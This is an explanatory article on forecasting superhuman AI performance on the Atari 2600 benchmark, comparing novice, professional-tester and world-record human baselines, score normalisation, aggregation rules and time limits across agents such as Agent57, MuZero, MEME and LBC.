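# Forecasting superhuman performance on a benchmark: how the choice of human baseline sets the date

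## What a forecast of superhuman performance is made of

A forecast of superhuman performance is a prediction that a machine will score higher than humans on some test by some date. Whether it comes true depends partly on which humans the machine has to beat. A beginner, a paid professional and a world-record holder can score so differently on the same task that a machine passes one years before another.

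Atari 2600 video games are a clear example. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) described a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind that beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set. A year earlier, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) had objected that this standard score was far below what the best players achieve. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) repeated the objection after Agent57, arguing that machines were still far from superhuman. The papers disagreed about which human score the programs should be compared with.

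A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. The human baseline is the human score they compare with the machine's.

### The Atari benchmark

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) turned it into a benchmark with software that imitates the console and lets a program play the games. The program normally receives the screen a person would see, at 160 by 210 pixels, and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The score is the game's own points. One play, or episode, ends when the game is over or a time limit runs out.

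The games range from Pong, where the player moves a paddle, to Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a labyrinth. Bellemare and colleagues liked them partly because people outside AI research had designed them for human players, so no AI researcher could have shaped the test to suit a favourite method.

### The pieces

Nobody could settle a forecast such as "By the end of 2020 a machine will be superhuman at Atari games" without specifying several details it leaves out, even though it sounds definite.

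| Piece | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Which tasks count | The 57 games on which DeepMind tested Agent57 |
| Scoring rule | How an attempt becomes a number | The points on the screen when the game ends |
| Human baseline | The human score to beat | A beginner's average over five plays |
| Test conditions | What the player may see, use and spend | Play stops after 30 minutes |
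| Aggregation rule | How results on many tasks become one verdict | Above the baseline on every game |
| Date | The last day on which a pass counts | 31 December 2020 |
| Resolver | Who decides, and on what evidence | A named judge who goes by published papers |

Even the task set varies between papers. Badia and colleagues used 57 Atari games, while Toromanoff and colleagues trained their programs on 61.

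The scoring rule needs a second step on Atari, because the games hand out points on wildly different scales. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a summary of DeepMind's work on an earlier Atari program, gives the usual conversion:

human-normalised score = 100 × (machine's score − random-play score) / (human score − random-play score)

Random play scores 0%, and the human, a professional games tester, scores 100%. A machine at 200% beat random play by twice as much as the tester did.

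Test conditions can change a result as much as the baseline does. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score grows with playing time. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that a 30-minute limit yields about six times the score of a 5-minute limit, and that published work had used both. Human record scores came from several hours of play, so comparing them directly with the score of a program stopped after half an hour is rather unfair to the program. Test conditions can also favor the program. The emulated console always responds the same way to the same actions, so a program can memorize a winning sequence. To prevent this, many researchers make the console repeat the player's previous action at random moments.

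The same scores can count as superhuman under one aggregation rule but not under another. Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to an earlier program, had a median human-normalised score of about 200% across the Atari games and a mean of about 800%, which was pulled up by enormous scores on a few games. Both figures are well above the tester's 100%. But according to Badia and colleagues, no single program before Agent57 had passed 100% on all 57 games, so Rainbow does not count as superhuman under a rule that requires beating the tester on every game.

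### From the novice to the record holder

The lowest human baseline is a person who has never done the task before. Bellemare and colleagues had a beginner, new to Atari 2600 games, play a selection of them five times each and averaged the scores. For five of these games, they list the beginner's scores beside those of their learning programs. One fairly simple program, which tracked which colours appeared in each part of the screen, beat the beginner on all five, including by 2,069 points to 820 in Zaxxon and by 6,459 to 6,087 in H.E.R.O. If "superhuman" means better than a novice, machines were superhuman on those five games in 2012.

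The beginner was a very weak baseline. A program that pressed buttons at random did slightly better at Boxing (−1 against −2), and one that repeated a single action did slightly better at Seaquest (160 against 156). With this beginner as the human baseline, the formula above gives the learning program, which scored 16 at Boxing, a meaningless −1,700%, because the beginner scored below random play. Bellemare and colleagues said they offered the beginner's scores only as a rough guide to how well the programs were doing, not as accurate human benchmarks.

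An average person is a higher bar on most tasks, though "average" needs a population. In answer to the question "compared to which humans?", *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most mental tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A machine that scores above the median is better than half of such adults. Both works treat that as reaching human level, and few people would call it superhuman, but a forecast of only "better than humans" could mean this. The median adult is a low bar on a task that few people practise, such as the board game Go.

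A reference tester is one person, or a very few, whose measured scores stand for human performance in general, such as the professional whose scores are used in the Atari formula. "Superhuman" then means scoring higher than the tester did on those tasks in those sessions. The tester may be good or bad at a given game, and readers can't tell which from the label.

A typical-professional baseline compares the system with the middle of a trained group rather than with one individual. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which defines levels of AGI, uses something close to this. A "Competent" system on its scale reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. The scale counts only adults who have the skill in question, so for written English it would include people who are literate and fluent, a broader group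 than professional writers but narrower than all adults. *From AGI to ASI* equates its median human with the "Competent" level, which seems hasty because the median human matches the median skilled adult only where nearly everyone has the skill.

An expert panel is an even harder baseline to beat, at least when its members pool their answers and catch one another's mistakes. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) uses this kind of baseline to define superhuman performance at its top level. A machine must surpass "expert ensembles" who work under the same constraints, including price caps. Its average lead on a family of tasks, divided by the standard error of that lead, must also reach a threshold, with a suggested value of 2, to exclude leads that could easily be luck.

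Researchers can also use the best performer in a sample as the baseline. Burnell and colleagues describe this as somewhat stronger than asking for the 99th percentile, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The top score depends on one person, perhaps on one good day, and it tends to rise as more people take the test. A forecast that a machine will beat "the best of our testers" is therefore harder to fulfil if researchers recruit two hundred testers instead of twenty, even though human ability is the same.

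The highest human baseline is the record, the best result that any human is known to have reached. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted this baseline for Atari, and a machine that beats it has outscored every human with a recorded score.

The order is approximate. A reference tester can be worse at an unfamiliar game than an ordinary enthusiast, and a good panel may outperform the best individual in a small sample.

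### Two meanings of "superhuman"

In one common use, a machine is superhuman on a task once it scores above 100% of the human baseline, whoever supplied the baseline. The critics of the Atari results also use the word this way. Toromanoff and colleagues sort games into five classes, from "failing" (under 1%) to "superhuman" (over 100%), but they set 100% at the record holder's score instead of the tester's.

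The other use is stricter. At Level 5, the top of Morris and colleagues' scale, a "Superhuman" system is one that "outperforms 100% of humans". This 100% is a share of the population, whereas the 100% in the first use is a ratio between scores. A program at 150% of a tester's score might outperform nearly everyone alive or only a modest majority, depending on how other people would have scored, which can't be worked out from the ratio.

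The difference changes how real systems are classified. *From AGI to ASI* gives AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of a system that is superhuman in a single domain. Morris and colleagues put it at Level 4, "Exceptional", along with the chess computer Deep Blue. They reserve Level 5 for AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which they judge to be better at that task than the world's top scientists. They call these placements approximate, so no single one should be relied on, but a forecast of "superhuman Go by the end of 2016" would be true by the usage of *From AGI to ASI* and false by the table in Morris and colleagues.

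The stricter meaning also includes abilities that no human has, and Morris and colleagues mention communicating with animals as a possible example. A machine that could do this would outperform all humans by definition, but without a human score to compare it with, there would be no date on which its score crossed a baseline.

### What it takes for a forecast to be wrong

A forecast is falsifiable if an observable event could show it to be false. "Machines will one day be superhuman at video games" falls short of this because it has no deadline and because a defender can choose the baseline after seeing the scores. Adding a date fixes only the first problem. With a deadline of 2020 and no named baseline, an optimist could still compare the machine's scores with the professional tester's, while a sceptic could compare them with the world records, and both would be using published numbers.

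A forecast resolves when the resolver checks the evidence against the resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether and when it came true, and declares the answer. A forecast with a deadline can resolve as true on any day before then, as soon as one machine passes, but it can resolve as false only after the deadline. Even then, a lack of reported successes may mean that nobody ran the full test. Toromanoff and colleagues estimated in 2019 that training an agent on a single Atari game took about a week on one graphics processor, which adds up to more than a year of processor time for all 61 games. A team with a strong new program might try ten games and stop, so whoever writes the criteria has to specify whether that counts as a failure.

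"Better than every human" is also awkward to resolve. Most people will never take the test, so no practical amount of testing could confirm the claim, though one person with a higher score would refute it. A world record is a workable substitute if the forecaster specifies whether it is the record at the time the question is written or at the time the machine takes the test.

Broad claims about general ability are hard to test without a clear rule for combining results across tasks. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system has not reached a given level of AGI, it is enough to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. But they also accept that a system may fail some tasks and keep its level, reasonably, since individual people have gaps too. They don't specify the share of tasks it must pass, though they think it is probably very high and probably below 100%.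 Without that number, a forecaster can't use the definition to settle a dispute in which a critic produces a failed task and a defender calls it untypical. They also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, so a forecast that relied on one would have to specify the version.

The resolver also has to decide whose measurements to trust. Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. The Atari literature shows why that might be worthwhile. A resolver who took published papers at face value would have accepted 2,311,815 points for Atlantis, the highest published score that Toromanoff and colleagues found. They concluded that it was almost certainly an error, because no program could collect that many points in the 30 minutes allowed.

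## The reference tester: how Atari got its human baseline

The human baseline in most Atari results is one unnamed person. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues presented the deep Q-network (DQN), a DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. For comparison, they had a professional games tester play the same games. Games testers look for faults in games before release, so they benefit from picking up unfamiliar games quickly but don't need to set record scores.

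### The protocol

The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 scored episodes of at most five minutes each, the same limit as in DQN's own test episodes. The tester used the same emulator as DQN and could not pause, save or reload, so there was no way to retry a difficult passage. Mnih and colleagues switched off the sound because DQN received only images. The tester's average score across the episodes became the human baseline for that game.

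Practice and scored play together took at most 3 hours and 40 minutes per game, or about 180 hours for all 49 games, which is only about a month of full-time work for one person.

In the first claim of human-level Atari play, Mnih and colleagues counted DQN as human-level on a game if it reached at least 75% of a single tester's score, on a scale where random play was 0% and the tester's score was 100%. DQN met this threshold on 29 of the 49 games, and they described it as comparable to the tester across the whole set.

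### From points to percentages

The rescaled figure, called the human-normalised score, is the agent's lead over random play as a percentage of the tester's lead. In the game Breakout, random play averages 1.7 points and the tester averaged 30.5, a lead of 28.8. An agent that averaged 88.1 would lead random play by 86.4 points, three times the tester's lead, so its human-normalised score would be 300%. An agent that averaged 16.1 would get 50%.

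The gap between random play and the tester is therefore the unit of measurement, and on some games it is tiny. In the basketball game Double Dunk, random play averages −18.6 and the tester −16.4, so only 2.2 points separate 0% from 100%. Agent57 averaged 23.93, or about 1,930%. Agent57 played well, but its percentage is so large mainly because the tester scored barely above random play.

An agent can also beat the tester's score without playing well. In Tennis, where the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, the tester averaged −8.3 and so usually lost to the console. MuZero, another DeepMind program, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. It averaged exactly 0, which counts as 154% of the tester's level, although an agent could get the same score without winning a point, as long as it didn't lose one.

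### One agent, four verdicts

An agent with human-normalised scores of 1,200%, 130%, 90%, 70% and 10% on five games has a mean of 300%, which looks clearly superhuman. Its median is 90%, just short of the tester. Its capped mean, which counts scores above 100% as 100% and scores below 0% as 0%, is 74%. If the agent must beat the tester on every game, it fails, because it does so on only two.

The capped mean reaches 100% only if the score on every game does, so as a pass mark it is nearly identical to the every-game rule. Unlike that rule, it also shows roughly how far an agent that falls short has to go. But it gives the same score to an agent slightly better than the tester and one fifty times better.

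The same disagreement appears among real agents. Badia and colleagues compared Agent57 on 57 games with several other agents, including MuZero and a version of R2D2 (an earlier DeepMind agent) with one of Agent57's components added.

| Aggregation rule | Agent57 | Modified R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,462% | 5,662% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 2,382% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 89.9% |
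| Games above the tester | 57 | 54 | 51 |

MuZero is the best of the three by mean and median and the worst by the other two rules. A few games account for much of its mean. Badia and colleagues report a score of 27,469% on Beam Rider, which alone adds about 480 percentage points to an average over 57 games. MuZero learned essentially nothing on Venture and did worse than random play on Skiing, at about −101%. These failures barely affect the mean, but each one lowers the capped mean by nearly two points.

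Badia and colleagues preferred the capped mean because they wanted to measure general ability, and it draws attention to the games on which an agent is still below the tester. This fits the benchmark's original purpose of testing whether one method could cope with many different games. Their own agent, Agent57, also wins by this measure, but they published the other averages and the score on every game, and wrote that Agent57 could still get much better average results.

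Reported means can also vary between papers. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) gives MuZero a mean of 4,998% and a median of 2,041%, well below the figures in the table, but the same count of 51 games above the tester. The scores may differ because the two teams cited different editions of the MuZero paper.

### Which scores count as the tester's

The 2015 paper covered 49 games, and the usual set now has 57. The eight additions are Berzerk, Defender, Phoenix, Pitfall!, Skiing, Solaris, Surround and Yars' Revenge. Badia and colleagues list human scores for these eight in the same column as the rest, but don't say who played them or when. The same tester may have played them under the 2015 rules, but we can't assume so. This matters for Agent57 because Pitfall! and Skiing were among the last games on which it passed the baseline.

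The tester's scores for the original 49 games are also in some doubt. For Alien, Badia and colleagues give the tester 7,127.7 points, but a lower figure of about 6,875 also circulates, and Mnih and colleagues appear to have originally printed that one. The difference is under 4%, but an agent that averaged 7,000 points would score 102% by the lower figure and 98% by the higher one. Agent57 averaged nearly 300,000 at Alien, so its result doesn't depend on the choice, but a forecast about an agent closer to the human score could.

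The higher figures are still in use. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists reference scores for 26 games, including 7,127.7 for Alien and 30.5 for Breakout. It credits the scores to Mnih and colleagues and notes that DQN Zoo, DeepMind's public collection of Atari agents, distributes the same values. If the original score for Alien was 6,875, that credit is slightly wrong, and somebody revised or remeasured the tester's results after 2015.

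Eleven years after the tester's sessions, Lu and colleagues used the scores to compare machines with one another, not to show that a machine had beaten a human. They studied agents that learn a model of a game and practise inside it. They froze each agent's finished model, trained a new player entirely within it, and tested that player on the real game. The new player usually did much worse than the original agent. In Pong, the average score for an agent called STORM fell from 18.7 to −21.0, the lowest possible. To compare these falls across games, Lu and colleagues divided each one by the gap between the tester's score and that of random play. The gap in Pong is 35.3 points, so STORM's loss was about 112% of it.

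### Agent57 and the last six games

Many Atari agents before Agent57 failed for one of two reasons. In games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring any points, so an agent that learns only from points has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, the player races downhill through gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty. The score arrives only at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier moves was the mistake.

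Agent57 addressed the first problem by adding a reward for reaching situations it hadn't seen before. It learned a family of 32 playing styles, which ranged from very exploratory to purely score-seeking and also differed in how much weight they gave to distant rewards. A controller tracked which styles were earning the most and chose among them as training went on. On Skiing, the controller soon settled on a style that gave great weight to distant rewards, which made the results noisy and the learning slow.

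Badia and colleagues trained the agent separately on each game, with the same settings. It beat the tester's score on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play. The other six took longer. They included Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, and the last was Skiing, at 78 billion frames. The console shows 60 frames a second, so 78 billion frames are about 41 years of continuous play. Beating the tester's score on Skiing may have resolved a forecast that AI experts made in a 2016 survey.

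Agent57 only narrowly beat the tester on Skiing, averaging −4,202.6 against −4,336.9, a human-normalised score of 101%. Badia and colleagues report a spread of about 608 points around the agent's average. If that is the standard deviation across their six training runs, the standard error is about 248 points, nearly twice the lead of 134. On the same assumption, the lead on Private Eye is about 10,100 points and the standard error about 12,000. They also used the highest average the agent reached during training as its final score, which helped it a little because the highest point is partly luck when scores fluctuate this much.

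Agent57 may also have had more playing time than the human tester. Its episodes could last 30 minutes. If the human scores in the 57-game table come from five-minute episodes, as in the 2015 protocol, the longer limit favoured the agent in games such as Atlantis.

Better evidence came two years later from MEME, an agent that Kapturowski and colleagues built by removing bottlenecks in Agent57's learning. It passed the same baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, 200 times fewer than Agent57 needed. That figure compares only each agent's slowest game. On individual games, the reduction ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing, with a median of 35-fold. Kapturowski and colleagues had tuned MEME's settings on eight games, several of them among the hardest, so some of the gain may come from that choice of games.

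They also checked how much the result depended on luck by repeatedly drawing three of their six training runs per game and counting how many games the agent passed. The 95% interval was 57 to 57. Results were similar with randomly repeated actions, a safeguard Badia and colleagues had not used. After MEME, there was much less reason to doubt that machines could beat these 57 scores.

### The case for a single tester

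Researchers can control the conditions under which a paid tester plays. Mnih and colleagues knew which emulator the tester used, how long each episode lasted and that there was no sound, and they could test DQN under the same conditions. Someone who takes a score from a magazine or a players' website has to accept whatever conditions the player chose. Testing one person also takes less time. The same protocol with a hundred people would have taken around 18,000 hours, and a DeepMind team in 2015 had little reason to spend that long on a comparison for one chart.

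The human scores have also barely changed. Because researchers kept dividing by the same numbers, a reader can compare a result from 2020 with one from 2022 and see how much the machines improved, without having to account for changes in human performance. This is very convenient for forecasters, who know the threshold before they make a forecast and don't have to worry that an unusually good human game will raise it.

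The best argument, though, is that the tester's exact skill often doesn't matter. Badia and colleagues defend the scores as a guide to "reasonable performance", and a rough guide is enough for that. MuZero fell short of the tester on six games, scoring below 4% of the tester's lead over random play on five of them and 22% on the sixth, Private Eye. If that lead had been half as large, MuZero would still have fallen short on all six. Almost any competent human's score would separate agents that have learned a game from agents that haven't.

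### How good was the tester?

The tester's exact level matters more when the question is whether a machine is better than humans. If the tester had averaged 135 points more at Skiing, Agent57 would have beaten the tester at 56 games instead of 57, and Badia and colleagues could not have claimed that it beat the human benchmark on every game.

The tester's level also varied a great deal from game to game, so a score of "100% human" is impressive in Skiing but rather modest in Breakout. Badia and colleagues call the Skiing baseline very competitive and put the best possible score at −3,272. The tester covered about 92% of the distance from random play to the best possible score in Skiing, and about 85% in Pong. In Boxing, the tester averaged 12.1 points, while agents reach 100. In Breakout, the tester scored 30.5 and MuZero scored 864, so the tester covered only about 3% of the distance from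 random play to MuZero's score.

These percentages compare the tester with the best possible or best machine score, not with other people. Three per cent at Breakout might be typical or poor for someone with two hours' practice. The protocol can't settle this, because more episodes make the estimate of one person's average more precise but provide no information about how much people differ. The two-hour limit is also arbitrary. Most people would presumably still be improving at that point, and a tester with twenty hours of practice would have produced a different baseline under the same rules. Badia and colleagues accept that the scores may underestimate what humans can do, and the world records that critics proposed instead are far higher on many games.

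The wording of later papers hides some of this. Mnih and colleagues wrote of "a professional human games tester". In 2020 Badia and colleagues labelled the baseline's column in their table "Average Human", and in 2022 Kapturowski and colleagues wrote of "above average-human performance". The number is an average over one person's episodes. Nobody had measured the score of a typical person, but readers could easily take the number for that.

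The protocol matched what the two players could see but not how much they practised. The tester's two hours of practice on each game came to 432,000 frames at 60 frames a second. To pass the tester on its slowest game, MEME needed about 900 times as many frames, and Agent57 about 180,000 times as many. A separate test, Atari 100k, limits agents to 400,000 frames on each of 26 games, a little under two hours of play. Lu and colleagues trained an agent called Simulus within this limit, and by their figures it outscored the tester on 13 of the 26 games. It scored 20.8 in Pong against the tester's 14.6, but only 606 in Alien against 7,127.7. This was a single training run, and the 26 games leave out some of the hardest, including Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing. A forecast that machines will beat the tester after equal practice would therefore come true later than one that allows unlimited training,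 even if both use the same human scores.

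## The best human: the world-record baseline on Atari

The tester had two hours to learn each game, while the best Atari players have had decades. To measure the difference, Toromanoff and colleagues used records from Twin Galaxies, a website that tracks video-game records. On 25 July 2019 it listed a record for 58 of the 61 games they were studying, all except Double Dunk, Elevator Action and Tennis.

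Some of the records weren't scores. The Enduro record, for example, was a distance, so Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate how many points it was worth. They also mark the Boxing, Pong and Skiing records as estimates. Those three figures are fairly safe because they are also the best scores the games allow. The Enduro figure, a round 9,500 points, is less certain.

On the tester's scale, the median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. So on half of the games, the record holder's lead over random play was at least 44 times the tester's. Toromanoff and colleagues labeled the tester's scores "beginner" in their chart, although the tester was a professional hired by Mnih and colleagues.

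The mean is much less informative than the median, because one game, Video Pinball, accounts for about 85% of it. Toromanoff and colleagues report an average of 15,721 points for random play and 17,668 for the tester, so fewer than 2,000 points separate 0% from 100%. The record is 89,218,328 points, or about 4.6 million per cent. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) lists random play in Video Pinball at 0 points instead. That change alone lowers the record to about 505,000% and the mean for all games to roughly 24,000%.

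The records exceed the tester's scores by different amounts. On the tester's scale, the Skiing record is only about 109% and the Private Eye record about 146%, so replacing the tester with the record holder makes the baseline only a little harder to beat in these two games.

### From the tester's scale to the record's

The record-normalised score uses the same formula as the human-normalised score, with the record in place of the tester's average.

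Toromanoff and colleagues applied the world-record baseline to the published scores of Rainbow, then one of the strongest agents. Rainbow's median score fell from about 200% to 4.2% and its mean from about 800% to 24%. It beat two of the 58 records. Rainbow played exactly as well as before, but the change of baseline would have made a benchmark that looked nearly finished look barely begun.

Two games show how the conversion works. The records below come from Toromanoff and colleagues and the other scores from Fan and colleagues, all rounded to whole points.

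| | Alien | Amidar |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 228 | 6 |
| Tester | 7,128 | 1,720 |
| World record | 251,916 | 104,159 |
| Agent57 | 297,638 | 29,660 |
| Tester's lead over random play | 6,900 | 1,714 |
| Record's lead over random play | 251,688 | 104,153 |
| Agent57's lead over random play | 297,410 | 29,654 |
| Agent57, human-normalised | 4,310% | 1,730% |
| Agent57, record-normalised | 118% | 28% |

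In Alien, Agent57's lead over random play is 297,410 points, which is 43.1 times the tester's lead of 6,900 and gives a human-normalised score of 4,310%. It is also 118% of the record holder's lead of 251,688, so Agent57 beat the best human too. In Amidar, Agent57's lead of 29,654 points is 17.3 times the tester's but 0.28 times the record holder's. Agent57 is far above the tester in both games, and a reader couldn't tell from the two human-normalised scores that it beat the record in Alien and fell well short of it in Amidar.

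Changing the baseline can also reverse the order of an agent's results. Skiing was Agent57's worst game relative to the tester, at 101% of the tester's score. Yet Agent57 reached 93% of the record in Skiing, compared with 28% in Amidar. Both Agent57 and the tester were close to perfect in Skiing, so Agent57 could not beat the tester by much.

Even with records as the baseline, the result depends on how scores are aggregated. In *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, Jiajun Fan calculated that Agent57's mean record-normalised score was about 126%. By that measure Agent57 was better than the record holders, although it fell short of most of their records. A few games with low records pulled up the mean. In Star Gunner, Agent57 averaged 839,574 points against a record of 77,400, or nearly 1,100%. Toromanoff and colleagues had limited this effect in their averages by counting endless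 games as 200%, and they considered the median more relevant.

### Why the early agents fell so far short

Toromanoff and colleagues also examined the agents' mistakes. Rainbow and similar programs learned from rewards cut to the range from −1 to 1, so a large reward counted no more than a small one. In Bowling, where a perfect game scores 300, their agent therefore learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In River Raid, a person who has seen a fuel gauge knows without trial and error that collecting fuel lets them play for longer, but the agent shot the fuel containers for immediate points.

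In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and spent the rest of its training collecting it. These habits matter little when the agent is compared with a tester who has had two hours' practice, but a great deal when it is compared with a record holder, who has usually found the highest-scoring way to play.

Later agents overcame some of these problems. By Fan and colleagues' figures, the agent MEME averaged 87,793 points in Bank Heist, above the record of 82,058. Other problems have lasted longer. In Kangaroo, Agent57 averaged only 24,034 points, far below the record of 1,424,600.

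### How long a game may last

To compare agents with record holders, Toromanoff and colleagues drew up a set of rules called SABER, the Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent can use all 18 joystick actions, and the console repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time. The agent doesn't receive a signal when it loses a life. Its reported score is the average of 100 consecutive games during training, which prevents researchers from picking its best moment.

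SABER's most unusual rule lets a game last up to 100 hours but stops it if the agent goes five minutes without scoring. Toromanoff and colleagues added the five-minute limit because some games froze. In BattleZone, an emulator bug could leave an agent playing for more than 20 hours without scoring or reaching the end.

They trained Rainbow and their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, under these rules. Rainbow-IQN adds a finer method of predicting the range of scores an action might lead to. They recorded each agent's score after 5 minutes, after 30 minutes and at the end of the game.

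| Time limit | Rainbow: median | Rainbow: records beaten | Rainbow-IQN: median | Rainbow-IQN: records beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 | 2.61% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 | 2.81% | 1 |
| None (SABER) | 2.83% | 3 | 3.13% | 4 |

Rainbow-IQN beat no records, one or four depending on the time limit, though the medians hardly changed. Three of the four were in Asteroids, Atlantis and Defender, where the agent was still alive and scoring after 100 hours. Toromanoff and colleagues treated its score in these games as infinite. In Asteroids, Rainbow scored under 1% of the record, while Rainbow-IQN, which had learned not to die, kept playing indefinitely in all five of its training runs. A small difference in skill can therefore take an agent from far below the record to superhuman if the game has no natural end.

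The other SABER rules also affect scores. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with repeated actions, all 18 joystick moves and no signal for lost lives, while keeping the 30-minute limit. Its median fell to 2.61%, from 4.2% in the original Rainbow paper. This drop is nearly as large as the improvement from DQN to Rainbow, which took several years.

Fan argued in the *Review* for keeping the 30-minute limit because a limit favours agents that find the best way to play and score quickly, and because some games would never end without one, such as when an agent goes round in circles in Kangaroo. SABER's five-minute rule deals with an agent that circles without scoring, but not with one that keeps collecting the same small bonus, behaviour that Toromanoff and colleagues themselves saw in Kangaroo, Bank Heist and three other games.

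Fan's first reason is a good one for comparing machines with one another, although the time limit can hide differences between them. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three of the best agents of that period had almost the same scores because all three were still playing when time ran out. The reason is weaker for comparing an agent with a person who played for several hours, because an agent that scores lower may just have run out of time.

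The Atlantis record, for example, is 10,604,840 points. LBC, the agent in *Learnable Behavior Control*, averaged 3,824,506 with a 30-minute limit, so Fan and colleagues could not count the record as beaten. If LBC had kept scoring at the same rate, it would have passed the record after about 83 minutes.

### When the score counter runs out

The Asterix record is 1,000,000 points. LBC scored 999,999, but the one-point gap probably has little to do with how well it played. When an agent's score in Asterix reaches a million, the emulator subtracts a million points. Toromanoff and colleagues noticed this when an agent's scores climbed towards a million and then collapsed to apparently random values, although it was still playing almost perfectly. A weaker agent that stopped just below a million could therefore get a higher reported score than a better one that went past it.

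They found the same fault in Defender and Video Pinball, where the records are about 6 million and 89 million points. A researcher who uses the emulator's running total can never report a score above those records. Agent57, MuZero and LBC all have reported scores between 980,000 and 1,000,000 in Video Pinball, which suggests that the counter limited their scores more than their play did. Toromanoff and colleagues recommended ignoring any sudden loss of that size, since no ordinary event in the 61 games takes more than 1,000 points from a player.

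LBC's reported average is exactly 999,999 in seven games, including Phoenix and Road Runner, where the records are higher. Skill alone is unlikely to produce the same average in seven different games. LBC's scores in other games are well above a million, so any ceiling applies only to particular games.

The human records have similar ceilings. Three of the 58 are exactly 999,999 and four are exactly 1,000,000. In Seaquest, the record is 999,999 and LBC's score is 1,000,000, so LBC beats the record by one point. The Asterix and Seaquest results are practically the same, but a forecaster who counts records has to mark Asterix as a failure and Seaquest as a success.

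### How many records machines have beaten

Fan and colleagues reported in 2023 that LBC had beaten 24 of 57 records. LBC trains three players together and blends their choices of action. A controller adjusts each player's weight and randomness according to which blends have been scoring well and which it has rarely tried. LBC's predecessor, GDI (Generalized Data Distribution Iteration), drew its variety of behaviour from a single player.

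The *Review* counts an agent that equals a record as having beaten it. This is necessary in a game such as Pong, where the record is 21, the maximum possible score, but it also adds several successes to each agent's total. The table compares the scores that Fan and colleagues list with the records that Toromanoff and colleagues collected, for the 54 games in both papers. The GDI figures are for the stronger of its two versions.

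| Agent | Frames of training | Records equalled or beaten, of 54 | Records strictly beaten, of 54 | Games above the tester, of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 100 billion | 16 | 15 | 57 |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 17 | 14 | 51 |
| GDI | 200 million | 20 | 16 | 50 |
| MEME | 1 billion | 13 | 13 | 57 |
| LBC | 1 billion | 22 | 18 | 51 |

The table gives LBC 22 records instead of 24 because the 2019 list has no world records for Double Dunk, Tennis or Surround. The two missing records are most likely Double Dunk and Tennis, where LBC averaged 24 points each. In Surround, LBC didn't beat even the tester.

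Ranking the agents by how many world records they beat almost reverses their ranking by how many games they beat the tester in. Agent57 and MEME are the only two that beat the tester in every game, but they beat fewer records than the other three. LBC beats the most records but loses to the tester in six games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye. Counting records favours an agent that is extraordinary in some games and poor in others, while requiring an agent to beat the tester in every game favours one that is at least decent at everything. A forecast about "general" game-playing ability could reasonably use either rule, though the two would reward different research.

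More training didn't lead to more records either. GDI trained on 500 times fewer frames than Agent57 and equalled or beat four more records.

Different machines also beat different records. LBC missed the records in Bank Heist, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man, but MEME beat the one in Bank Heist, Agent57 and MuZero beat the one in Frostbite, and Go-Explore, an agent designed for games that need a lot of exploration, beat the one in Ms. Pac-Man. Together these agents equalled or beat 25 of the 54 records. A forecast that some machine will beat each record is therefore easier to fulfil than one that requires a single machine to beat them all, but on these scores neither was close to coming true.

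### Averages against best performances

A record is a player's best game, usually out of a great many, whereas an agent's reported score is an average. Suppose a person and a machine both average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, and random play scores 0. If their scores follow a bell curve, the person's best score in 1,000 games will be around 165. The machine's record-normalised score, based on its average of 100, is then about 61%, which makes it look much worse than the person even though they play equally well.

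Agent57 missed tying the human record in Pong this way. It averaged 20.67 points, and since the maximum is 21, at least two-thirds of the games in that average must have been perfect. The human record required only one perfect game. In Skiing, MEME averaged −3,273.43 against a record of −3,272, which is also the best possible score, so MEME could have tied it only by skiing perfectly every time.

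Defenders of the record baseline can argue that it rules out luck, since a machine passes only if its average game beats the best game any human has recorded. This argument is convincing when a machine passes, but when one fails, readers can't tell whether it plays worse than the record holder or scored lower only because its average was compared with a human's best game.

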